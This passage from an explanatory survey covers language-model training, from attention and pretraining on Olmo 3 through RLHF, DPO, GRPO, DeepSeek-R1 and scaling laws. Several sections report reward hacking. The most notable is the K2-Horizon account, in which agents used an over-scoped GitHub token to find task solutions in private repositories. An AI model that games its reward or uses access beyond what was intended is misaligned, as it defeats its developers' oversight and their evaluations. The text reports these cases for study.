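where d is the length of the embedding. The fastest wave repeats about every 6 positions and the slowest about every 63,000, so each position gets its own pattern. Olmo 3 uses a later method, rotary embedding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their position. How well two vectors match then depends on the distance between the tokens.

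### Attention

Attention moves information between positions. The network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Comparing the query at one position with the key at another gives a weight, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d_k ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

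Suppose keys have four numbers, so that √d_k is 2, and the query at "sat" is (2, 0, 2, 0):

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 2) |
| sat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The output at "sat" is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (0.33, 1.58). Most of it comes from "cat", so the later layers receive information about what sat.

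Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with the length of the keys. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With 64 numbers in each, a typical score would have a magnitude of about 8 without the division, large enough for the softmax to put nearly all the weight on one token. The softmax's gradient is then close to zero, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would slow learning.

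At "cat", the model has to predict "sat", so information from "sat" must not reach that position. The causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. If the query at "cat" is (0, 2, 0, 2), the weights are 0.88 on "The", 0.12 on "cat" and 0 on "sat".

One set of weights gives only one blend of the earlier tokens. Each attention layer therefore runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs. The first transformer had eight heads per layer, and Vaswani and colleagues found that many appeared to follow the grammatical structure of sentences.

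Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts because the number of query–key pairs grows with the square of the length. Olmo 3 limits attention to a window of 4,096 tokens in three out of four layers.

### The rest of the network

After attention, a feed-forward network processes each position separately, using the same weights everywhere:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

In the first transformer, W₁ expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, max(0, ·) sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ reduces the result back to 512. With these proportions, the feed-forward network holds two thirds of a layer's weights.

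A residual connection adds the output of each attention or feed-forward step to its input:

new x = x + step(x)

Each step therefore only has to compute a change to the vector. The addition also gives the gradient a direct route back to the early layers. Normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range. The block repeats 6 times in the first transformer's decoder and 64 times in Olmo 3 32B.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple parameter count for the standard proportions:

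parameters outside the embedding tables ≈ 12 × layers × width²

*Nothing from Something*, a 2026 paper, trained a model with 12 layers and a width of 768, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The formula gives 85 million parameters. Embedding tables for 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions add 39 million, for a total of 124 million.

The network multiplies the final vector at "sat" by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, such as 0.5 for "on" and 0.1 for "down".

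### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/n) × sum of log p(true token | earlier tokens)

If a model gives the true tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25, their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 1.39, and the average is about 1.46 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, here about 4.3. A model that gave equal probability to about 4.3 tokens at each step, including the true one, would have the same loss.

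A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The 124-million-parameter model in *Nothing from Something* ended training with a loss of 2.99, a perplexity of about 20.

The loss can't reach zero, because a text usually has more than one possible continuation. If "cat" comes next 60 per cent of the time and "dog" 40 per cent, the best prediction is 0.6 and 0.4, and its average loss is 0.67. The loss above that minimum equals KL(p_data ‖ p_model), the divergence that maximum-likelihood training minimises. A model that gave "dog" a probability near zero would have a very high loss whenever "dog" came up. Cross-entropy therefore penalises the kind of omission seen in mode collapse, which a GAN's loss can leave unpenalised.

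The slope of the loss with respect to the true token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If p is 0.1, training pushes the score up with a strength of 0.9, and the push fades only as p approaches 1. The non-saturating GAN loss has the same form, but its probability comes from a discriminator that changes during training.

### Training every position at once

The causal mask makes training efficient. Since the output at each position depends only on the text up to that point, one forward pass gives a prediction for every position, and the software can score them all together. A sequence of 8,192 tokens supplies over 8,000 training examples. The input is always the real text, even where the model would have predicted something else. During generation, the model can't predict all the tokens at once, because each prediction depends on the tokens generated before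 it.

Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, which update a summary of the text one token at a time. They have to finish each position before starting the next, even in training, which leaves much of a chip's capacity for parallel arithmetic unused. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for 3.5 days on eight chips. It scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. An ensemble of recurrent networks had scored 26.3 with about eight times the computation.

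Some recent models use recurrence again, alongside attention. Ai2 (2026) reports that Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that mixes attention with linear recurrent layers, matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. This is a developer's result on one benchmark, but it suggests that a change of design can greatly reduce the training data a model needs.

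### What prediction rewards

Knowledge of grammar, facts and arithmetic lowers the loss, even though the loss contains no term for any of them. Learning subject–verb agreement helps a model assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Learning geography helps it predict the word after "The capital of Australia is". Most products seldom appear in text, so a model that has learned a procedure for multiplication can predict what follows "17 × 24 =" better than one that has only memorised examples.

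Suppose a model gets better at multiplication, and the probability it gives to the actual next token in a product rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by 2.2 nats. But if only one token in a thousand depends on multiplication, the average loss falls by about 0.002 nats. A large gain in one skill can therefore barely change the overall loss. Training also rewards the model for predicting common mistakes and falsehoods, since the target is the text as people wrote it.

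### Olmo 3's training data

Few developers publish enough for others to follow a training run from start to finish. *What Carries Forward* (2026) examined 41 models with downloadable weights and classed only 14 as open source or reproducible. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.

Most of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues used pages from 2013 to 2024 and discarded most of them:

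| Stage | Web documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Original collection | 252.6 |
| After filters for spam, length, repetition and language | 38.7 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |

They then sorted the documents into 24 topics and used a small classifier to score their quality. The classifier's positive examples were answers to questions and conversations with chatbots, so a high score partly reflects resemblance to that kind of text. Within each topic, they dropped the lowest-scoring 40 per cent and repeated the best documents up to seven times.

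To test this method, they trained models with a billion parameters and measured bits per byte, the loss on a correct answer in bits divided by the answer's length in bytes. Repeating the best documents gave 0.740 on mathematics, compared with 0.843 for the best version that simply kept the top-scoring documents.

The topic proportions also came from small experiments. Ettinger and colleagues trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted performance. This method assumes that what suits a small model also suits one a thousand times larger. They checked the web mixture on a billion-parameter model, where it improved the average result but gave slightly worse results on 13 of 54 tasks.

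The final dataset held 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 76 per cent, academic PDFs 14 per cent, code 7 per cent, and mathematical web pages and papers most of the rest.

### The pretraining run

The 32-billion-parameter model started from random weights and trained on 5.5 trillion of these tokens. Each update used 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens, so training took roughly 656,000 updates.

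The usual optimiser for language models is AdamW. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v), and takes a step of about

learning rate × m / √v

If a parameter's gradient stays the same from batch to batch, the ratio is about 1 and the step equals the learning rate, however small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero and the parameter hardly moves. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Ettinger and colleagues largely kept the training method of Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, a 2026 study, used AdamW with OLMo 2's architecture and training infrastructure.

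For Olmo 3 32B, the learning rate rose from zero to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 updates and then fell along a cosine curve to about a tenth of that. Large steps make fast progress early on, and smaller steps later let the model settle. To guard against sudden jumps, the software scaled down any gradient with a length above 1.

The run took about 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Including the later stages of training, the project took 56 days. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. Their estimate excludes the research that led to the training recipe.

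### Mid-training on selected data

After the main run, developers often continue next-token prediction on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset, a stage called mid-training. Olmo 3's mid-training dataset held 100 billion tokens:

| Kind of text | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Web pages and academic PDFs | 32 |
| Code | 20 |
| Mathematics | 19 |
| Questions and answers | 14 |
| Worked reasoning | 8 |
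| Instructions with responses | 6 |

More than half of the data was synthetic, much of it written or rewritten by other language models. The learning rate fell steadily to zero over this stage. Ettinger and colleagues ran the stage twice on the 32-billion-parameter model, with the data in different orders, and averaged the two sets of weights.

The model's average score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 on mathematics and from 29.8 to 39.7 on code. The two runs together increased the number of training tokens by less than 4 per cent. Part of the gain may come from the falling learning rate and the averaging, but a separate experiment shows how much the data matters. Ettinger and colleagues trained on two alternative mixtures of 100 billion tokens each, one without mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and the other without questions, answers and instructions.

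| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | Written answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without mathematics, code and reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 |
| Without questions, answers and instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 |

Models trained with equal compute and the same loss function thus had very different abilities. Comparisons of benchmark scores between models of different sizes have to account for these differences in training data.

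Test questions can also leak into the training data. Ettinger and colleagues found complete sets of benchmark questions in some existing datasets and removed them from the mid-training data. This lowered scores on some benchmarks but not others.

A final stage of 100 billion tokens extended the context, the amount of text the model can process at once, from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. Long documents made up about a third of this data. The mathematics score fell back to 61.4.

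Other developers train in similar stages. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 10 trillion general tokens, then on 1 trillion from the same collection after stricter filtering, and then on 0.9 trillion to lengthen its context. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an Apple model whose second stage used a smaller share of low-quality web pages and a larger share of code and mathematics.

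### Six operations per parameter per token

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The backward pass needs twice as many because it computes each weight's own gradient and also carries the sensitivity back to the previous layer. In symbols:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the main run of Olmo 3 32B, this gives

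6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP

The 300 billion tokens of mid-training and long-context training add about 5 per cent to the compute of Olmo 3's main run. By the same rule, training the 124-million-parameter model in *Nothing from Something* took about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/30,000 of the compute of that run. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 470 times as much compute as Olmo 3's main run.

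Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding tables out of N because doing so made their scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to scale, cleaner. The rule also omits the comparison of queries with keys, which has no parameters. By their formula, this comparison would add about 8 per cent for Olmo 3 32B at 8,192 tokens if every layer used full attention, and the sliding window reduces that. The omission matters more for small models with long contexts.

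The rule counts useful arithmetic, not time on the chips. By the end of the run, each chip was processing 1,960 tokens per second. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 32,500 chip-days, but the run took about 40,700, partly because of crashes and restarts.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In the models described so far, every token uses nearly all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of the feed-forward networks with a set of alternatives, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it:

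output = sum over chosen experts of router weight × expert(x)

The router chooses experts again for every token in every such layer. Training determines what each expert does. Despite the name, developers don't assign them subjects.

Suppose a model has 1 billion shared parameters and eight experts with 1 billion each, and the router chooses two experts per token. The model has 9 billion parameters, but only 3 billion are active for any one token. The other six experts are not used for that token in the forward pass and receive no gradient from it in the backward pass, so N in the 6ND rule is the number of active parameters. Different tokens go to different experts, so all eight experts can still learn over a whole batch.

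Instella-MoE, which *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents in full, has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active per token. Training it takes about 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP per token, compared with 9.6 × 10^10 for an ordinary model of the same size. This reduces the arithmetic, but the chips still have to hold all 16 billion parameters in memory.

Its developers report that it matches or beats other open models with a similar number of active parameters. This comparison favours mixture-of-experts models, which have many more parameters in total than ordinary models that do the same amount of arithmetic. Scaling studies can therefore no longer describe a model's size with a single parameter count.

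### A fixed target

In pretraining, an LLM is one network trained on one loss, and the correct next token stays the same as the model changes, so training avoids the cycles that can occur between a generator and a discriminator. Lower cross-entropy on the same held-out text always means better prediction of that text, whereas a GAN's loss is a poor measure of image quality.

Researchers can therefore compare the losses of different training runs if the runs use the same text and tokenizer. In *Nothing from Something*, a model trained on a filtered version of a web collection ended with a training loss of 2.90, compared with 2.99 for the model trained on the unfiltered version. The lower loss may only mean that the filtered text was easier to predict.

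The tokenizer affects the loss because the loss is an average per token. The three-token text in the example above had a total probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 and a loss of 1.46. If another tokenizer split the same text into two tokens, and a model gave it the same total probability, the loss would be 2.19. Measuring the loss in bits per byte avoids this problem. If the text is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.53.

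## How is a text predictor turned into an assistant that can reason?

A pretrained model continues a text in whatever way its training data makes likely. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers change this in post-training, the training that follows the prediction stages. They usually start by training the model to predict examples of good answers, then reward it based on its whole answers.

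### Supervised fine-tuning

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote others. They then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these responses. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining.

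Even at this first stage, a lower loss no longer guaranteed a better assistant. The held-out loss stopped improving after one pass over the demonstrations, but people preferred the model after more passes, so Ouyang and colleagues made 16. Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts a demonstration's exact wording, but an equally good response may be worded quite differently.

### The reward model

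Comparing responses takes less work than writing them. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues used these rankings to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer puts out a single number r instead of token probabilities. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid( r(preferred response) − r(other response) )

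If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model gives a probability of 0.73 that a person would prefer the first, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. The relativistic GAN loss has the same form, with a real image in place of the preferred response.

Contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. In one test, reward models were trained with each group of contractors left out in turn. They predicted the preferences of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy and those of the contractors left out with 69.6 per cent. The reward is therefore a noisy estimate of what a particular group of people likes, although it also predicts fairly well what others hired in the same way like.

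### The policy update and the penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the assistant, called the policy, to get high scores from the reward model. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes that response more or less likely depending on the score. SeqGAN did the same with a discriminator's score.

InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). A second network, the value model, estimates the reward to expect from the text so far. The advantage is roughly how much better the response turned out than this estimate, and a positive advantage raises the probabilities of the response's tokens. PPO also limits how much a single round of updates can change those probabilities.

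The policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy and π_SFT is the fine-tuned model that it started from. If the policy has become ten times as likely to write a certain response, the logarithm is 2.30, and with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.23 of its reward. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the starting model.

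The penalty is there because the reward model was trained mostly on responses from the fine-tuned model. Its scores are less reliable for very different text, so the policy may learn to produce responses that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking.

On prompts from OpenAI's customers, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the largest GPT-3. The small model almost certainly knew less, but it did what people asked. In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

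RLHF lowered the scores on some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary pretraining updates.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on an exact solution to the RLHF problem. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the policy that best balances reward against drift is

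π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that π_ref gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The best policy then gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

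The pairwise loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term, which nobody could compute in practice, cancels. What remains depends only on the policy and its starting point:

loss = −log sigmoid( β × log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β × log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other one. The two models start out identical, so the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the loss at β = 0.5 falls to 0.41.

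*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that its method matched or outperformed PPO-based methods with almost no tuning. It leaves open how well the method handles prompts unlike those in the training data, and whether a slight drop in performance late in training was a form of reward hacking.

### Checkable rewards

For some tasks, a program can check the answer and return a reward of 1 or 0. It can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a program in place of a learned judge.

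The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, developed. The value model in PPO is often about as large as the policy and has to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer, which is hard. GRPO drops it. The model instead writes a group of answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

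Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so a correct step in a wrong solution becomes less likely too. Such errors tend to average out over many answers.

The policy then maximises, averaged over the answers,

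min( ratio × A_i , clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i ) − β × KL divergence from a reference model

where the ratio is the new probability of the answer divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With ε = 0.2, the incentive to make a right answer more likely disappears once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, until the model writes new answers.

If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this becomes more common as training goes on, because the model gets more questions right on all eight attempts. Fewer answers in each batch then contribute to the update, and the gradient becomes noisier.

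Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much each question counts. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65. If four are right, their advantages add up to 4. Without the division, the totals would be 0.875 and 2, so the hard question would count for relatively less. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division because it favours questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, but notes that dropping it weakens the signal from a rare success on a hard question.

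### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was one of the first detailed public accounts of such training on a large model. DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a pretrained mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and applied GRPO without any supervised fine-tuning. It used fixed rules to reward the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in long runs.

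Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. After 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million answers, the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, up from 15.6 per cent at the start. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7 per cent. The answers also grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it was rewarded only for the result and the format. Part of the improvement came late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens and accuracy and answer length jumped.

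R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in stages:

| Version | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval (following instructions) | ArenaHard (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Checkable rewards only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1, first version | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
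| R1, second version | Checkable rewards | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1, third version | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1, final | Checkable rewards and reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Checkable rewards mostly improved mathematics, and the last stage mostly improved general helpfulness. The jump on ArenaHard may overstate the benefit to users. A language model judges that benchmark, and another, DeepSeek-V3, used ArenaHard's prompt format to judge the 66,000 comparisons on which DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model.

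DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. R1 couldn't use tools, and it improved little on software engineering, where testing each attempt took too long for large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Training on long tasks with tools

By 2026, developers were training models on such tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. The models' mid-training data already contained records of models using tools. The institute then used GRPO to train five separate copies, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. The instruction-following training also covered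 when to decline to answer.

In each attempt, the model works over many turns in an environment such as a sandbox (an isolated computer), a search engine or a simulated user. A program or another model scores the outcome. The record of an attempt includes both the model's tokens and the tools' replies, but training updates only the probabilities of the model's tokens. For tool use, each batch held 128 attempts at each of 16 tasks, and most of the five copies had up to 128,000 tokens of context. If every attempt at a task gets the same reward, the software discards that group of attempts and samples extra groups to fill the batch.

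Long attempts create problems that don't arise with maths questions, such as sandbox crashes. A reward of 0 after a crash would penalise the model for a fault it didn't cause. Dropping only the crashed attempt would bias the group's average, because crashes are more common in long attempts, so the software drops the whole group. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* also describes filtering out such failures.

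Some attempts also take far longer than others. To avoid leaving chips idle, K2-Horizon's system updates the model while attempts are still running, so different versions of the model can generate different parts of one attempt. The update weights each token by the ratio, capped at 2, of its probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it.

Averaging and combining the weights of the five copies took a few minutes and kept most of what each had gained. A last round of supervised fine-tuning then filled remaining gaps. The finished model scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a benchmark of tool use, ahead of the four other open models in its main comparison. The score doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because mid-training had already covered tool use and more fine-tuning followed the reinforcement learning.

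Other developers use similar methods. *GLM-5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on more than 10,000 real software-engineering environments and on terminal and search tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also trained specialists with GRPO but combined them through on-policy distillation, in which one model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. It trained for three levels of reasoning effort, which let users choose how much test-time compute to use.

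Models can exploit checkable rewards too. K2-Horizon's developers gave the sandboxes an access token for GitHub, a site that hosts code. By mistake, the token also gave access to the institute's private repositories, where the agents found solutions to their tasks. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model gets the same reward for copying a correct answer as for working it out, so training would encourage it to search for more leaks.

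### New abilities or more reliable ones?

R1-Zero's rise on AIME could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it now regularly solved problems it had already been able to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

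*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared pretrained models with their RL-trained versions on several mathematics benchmarks, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was correct. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when the models had only a few attempts at each, but the pretrained models caught up and overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds.

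Suppose, for example, that a pretrained model has a 10 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems out of 100 and no chance of solving the other 20, while the trained model always solves 70 and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 70 and the pretrained model about 8. With 64 attempts, the pretrained model solves about 80 and the trained model still solves 70, so training has made the model more reliable but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

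GRPO's design gives a reason to expect this. If the model never answers a problem correctly, every answer in each group is wrong, and the model can't learn from that problem. DeepSeek also says that V3-Base's pretraining, which included a lot of reasoning text, enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that starting a Qwen3 model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain without any training.

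The main objection to the pass@k result is that a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23 per cent of the problems given 256 attempts at each. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct, and argues that training does promote correct reasoning.

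Studies with artificial tasks provide more direct evidence for new abilities, since researchers can control which skills a task needs. One such task is Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes such studies where pass@k rose substantially after training. It argues that RLVR improves small steps the model can already do, which lets the model complete chains of steps it couldn't before.

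On this view, the two sides are partly describing the same process. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts, so even 256 attempts would usually all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem 36 per cent of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that in practice it could not solve before. Results from mathematics benchmarks may therefore understate what the same training does for long tasks that use tools.

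The dispute also matters less to users than to forecasters. Users benefit from reliability either way, because one right answer among 256 attempts is of little use unless something can pick it out. But if later training can only make a model more reliable at what it learned to do in pretraining, the gains should run out unless pretraining improves too.

### Reward models and discriminators

A reward model and a GAN discriminator both learn to score another model's outputs, and training that model against either can exploit the scorer's weaknesses. A reward model learns from comparisons showing which of two responses people (or another model) prefer, whereas a discriminator learns to tell real samples from generated ones, which requires no human judgements.

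A generator therefore does best against an ideal discriminator by reproducing the whole data distribution, while a policy does best against a reward model by writing the response with the highest score. Without the drift penalty, even a perfect reward model would push the policy towards a single response per prompt, just as a frozen discriminator would push a generator towards a single image.

Developers usually keep the reward model frozen while the policy trains. This avoids the circling seen in GANs, but the policy can keep exploiting any weakness it finds until developers collect new comparisons. A GAN's discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest output and can correct such weaknesses, but this means the generator's objective keeps changing.

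*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) brings a true discriminator into LLM training. Its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation, trains a student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a closed model that provides text but not its token probabilities. The student first trains on GPT-5-Chat's responses with cross-entropy, while the discriminator learns to score those responses above the student's, using the same pairwise loss used to train reward models. The discriminator then trains on the student's new responses, alternating with the student, which trains by reinforcement learning to raise the scores the discriminator gives its responses.

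SeqGAN followed nearly the same plan in 2016, but the new student starts from a capable language model, and its "real" examples are another model's answers. The experiments used 200,000 prompts from chatbot users, and GPT-4o scored the student's responses. GPT-4o is also a learned judge, so a student could raise its scores by copying the style of GPT-5-Chat without matching its accuracy. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) continued work on the approach.

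## How does prediction loss fall as models, data and compute grow?

A language model's loss on held-out text falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute, and a short formula fits this decline well over a wide range of scales. Three studies, published in 2017, 2020 and 2022, established most of this. The last two reached different conclusions about how to divide compute between parameters and data. Developers built several very large models following the 2020 recommendation, which turned out to be wrong.

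### Learning curves before transformers

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for four kinds of task on larger and larger subsets of the same data, using about 50 years of GPU time. For each subset, they searched for the model size that did best on held-out examples. The error followed a power law in the amount of data in every field, but the exponents differed a great deal:

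| Task | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Image classification (cross-entropy) | −0.35 |
| Speech recognition | −0.30 |
| Translation | −0.13 |
| Predicting the next character | −0.09 |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 |

With an exponent of −0.066, doubling the data cuts the loss by about 4 per cent, and halving the loss would take roughly 39,000 times as much data. Theoretical work had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would mean that halving the loss takes only four times or twice as much data, respectively.

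Better network designs lowered the loss curve without making it steeper. Two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent for predicting words, as did deeper and shallower versions of one of them. On the largest subsets, the loss was above the power law until Hestness and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate, so part of the apparent slowdown came from poor settings.

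They expected every curve to have three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. With more data, the error falls as a power law, until it levels off at a minimum that no amount of data removes. None of their real tasks reached that minimum.

### Kaplan and the case for bigger models

Kaplan and colleagues ran similar experiments on transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, using between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When only one factor limited the model, they found

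loss ∝ N^(−0.076) for parameters

loss ∝ D^(−0.095) for training tokens

loss ∝ C^(−0.050) for compute, divided in the best way between the two

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and N leaves out the embedding tables. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5 per cent. Increasing only the parameters or only the data brings smaller and smaller gains, because the other factor becomes the limit.

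The shape of the network mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The models were trained on web pages, but their loss on books and Wikipedia fell by nearly the same amount as their loss on web pages. This is some evidence that the gains carry over to other kinds of ordinary prose.

Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with a fixed amount of compute should train a very large model and stop long before its loss levels off. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model with about 29 times the parameters on only 3.5 times the data. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than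 two per parameter.

### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion after training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the compute-optimal split, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute.

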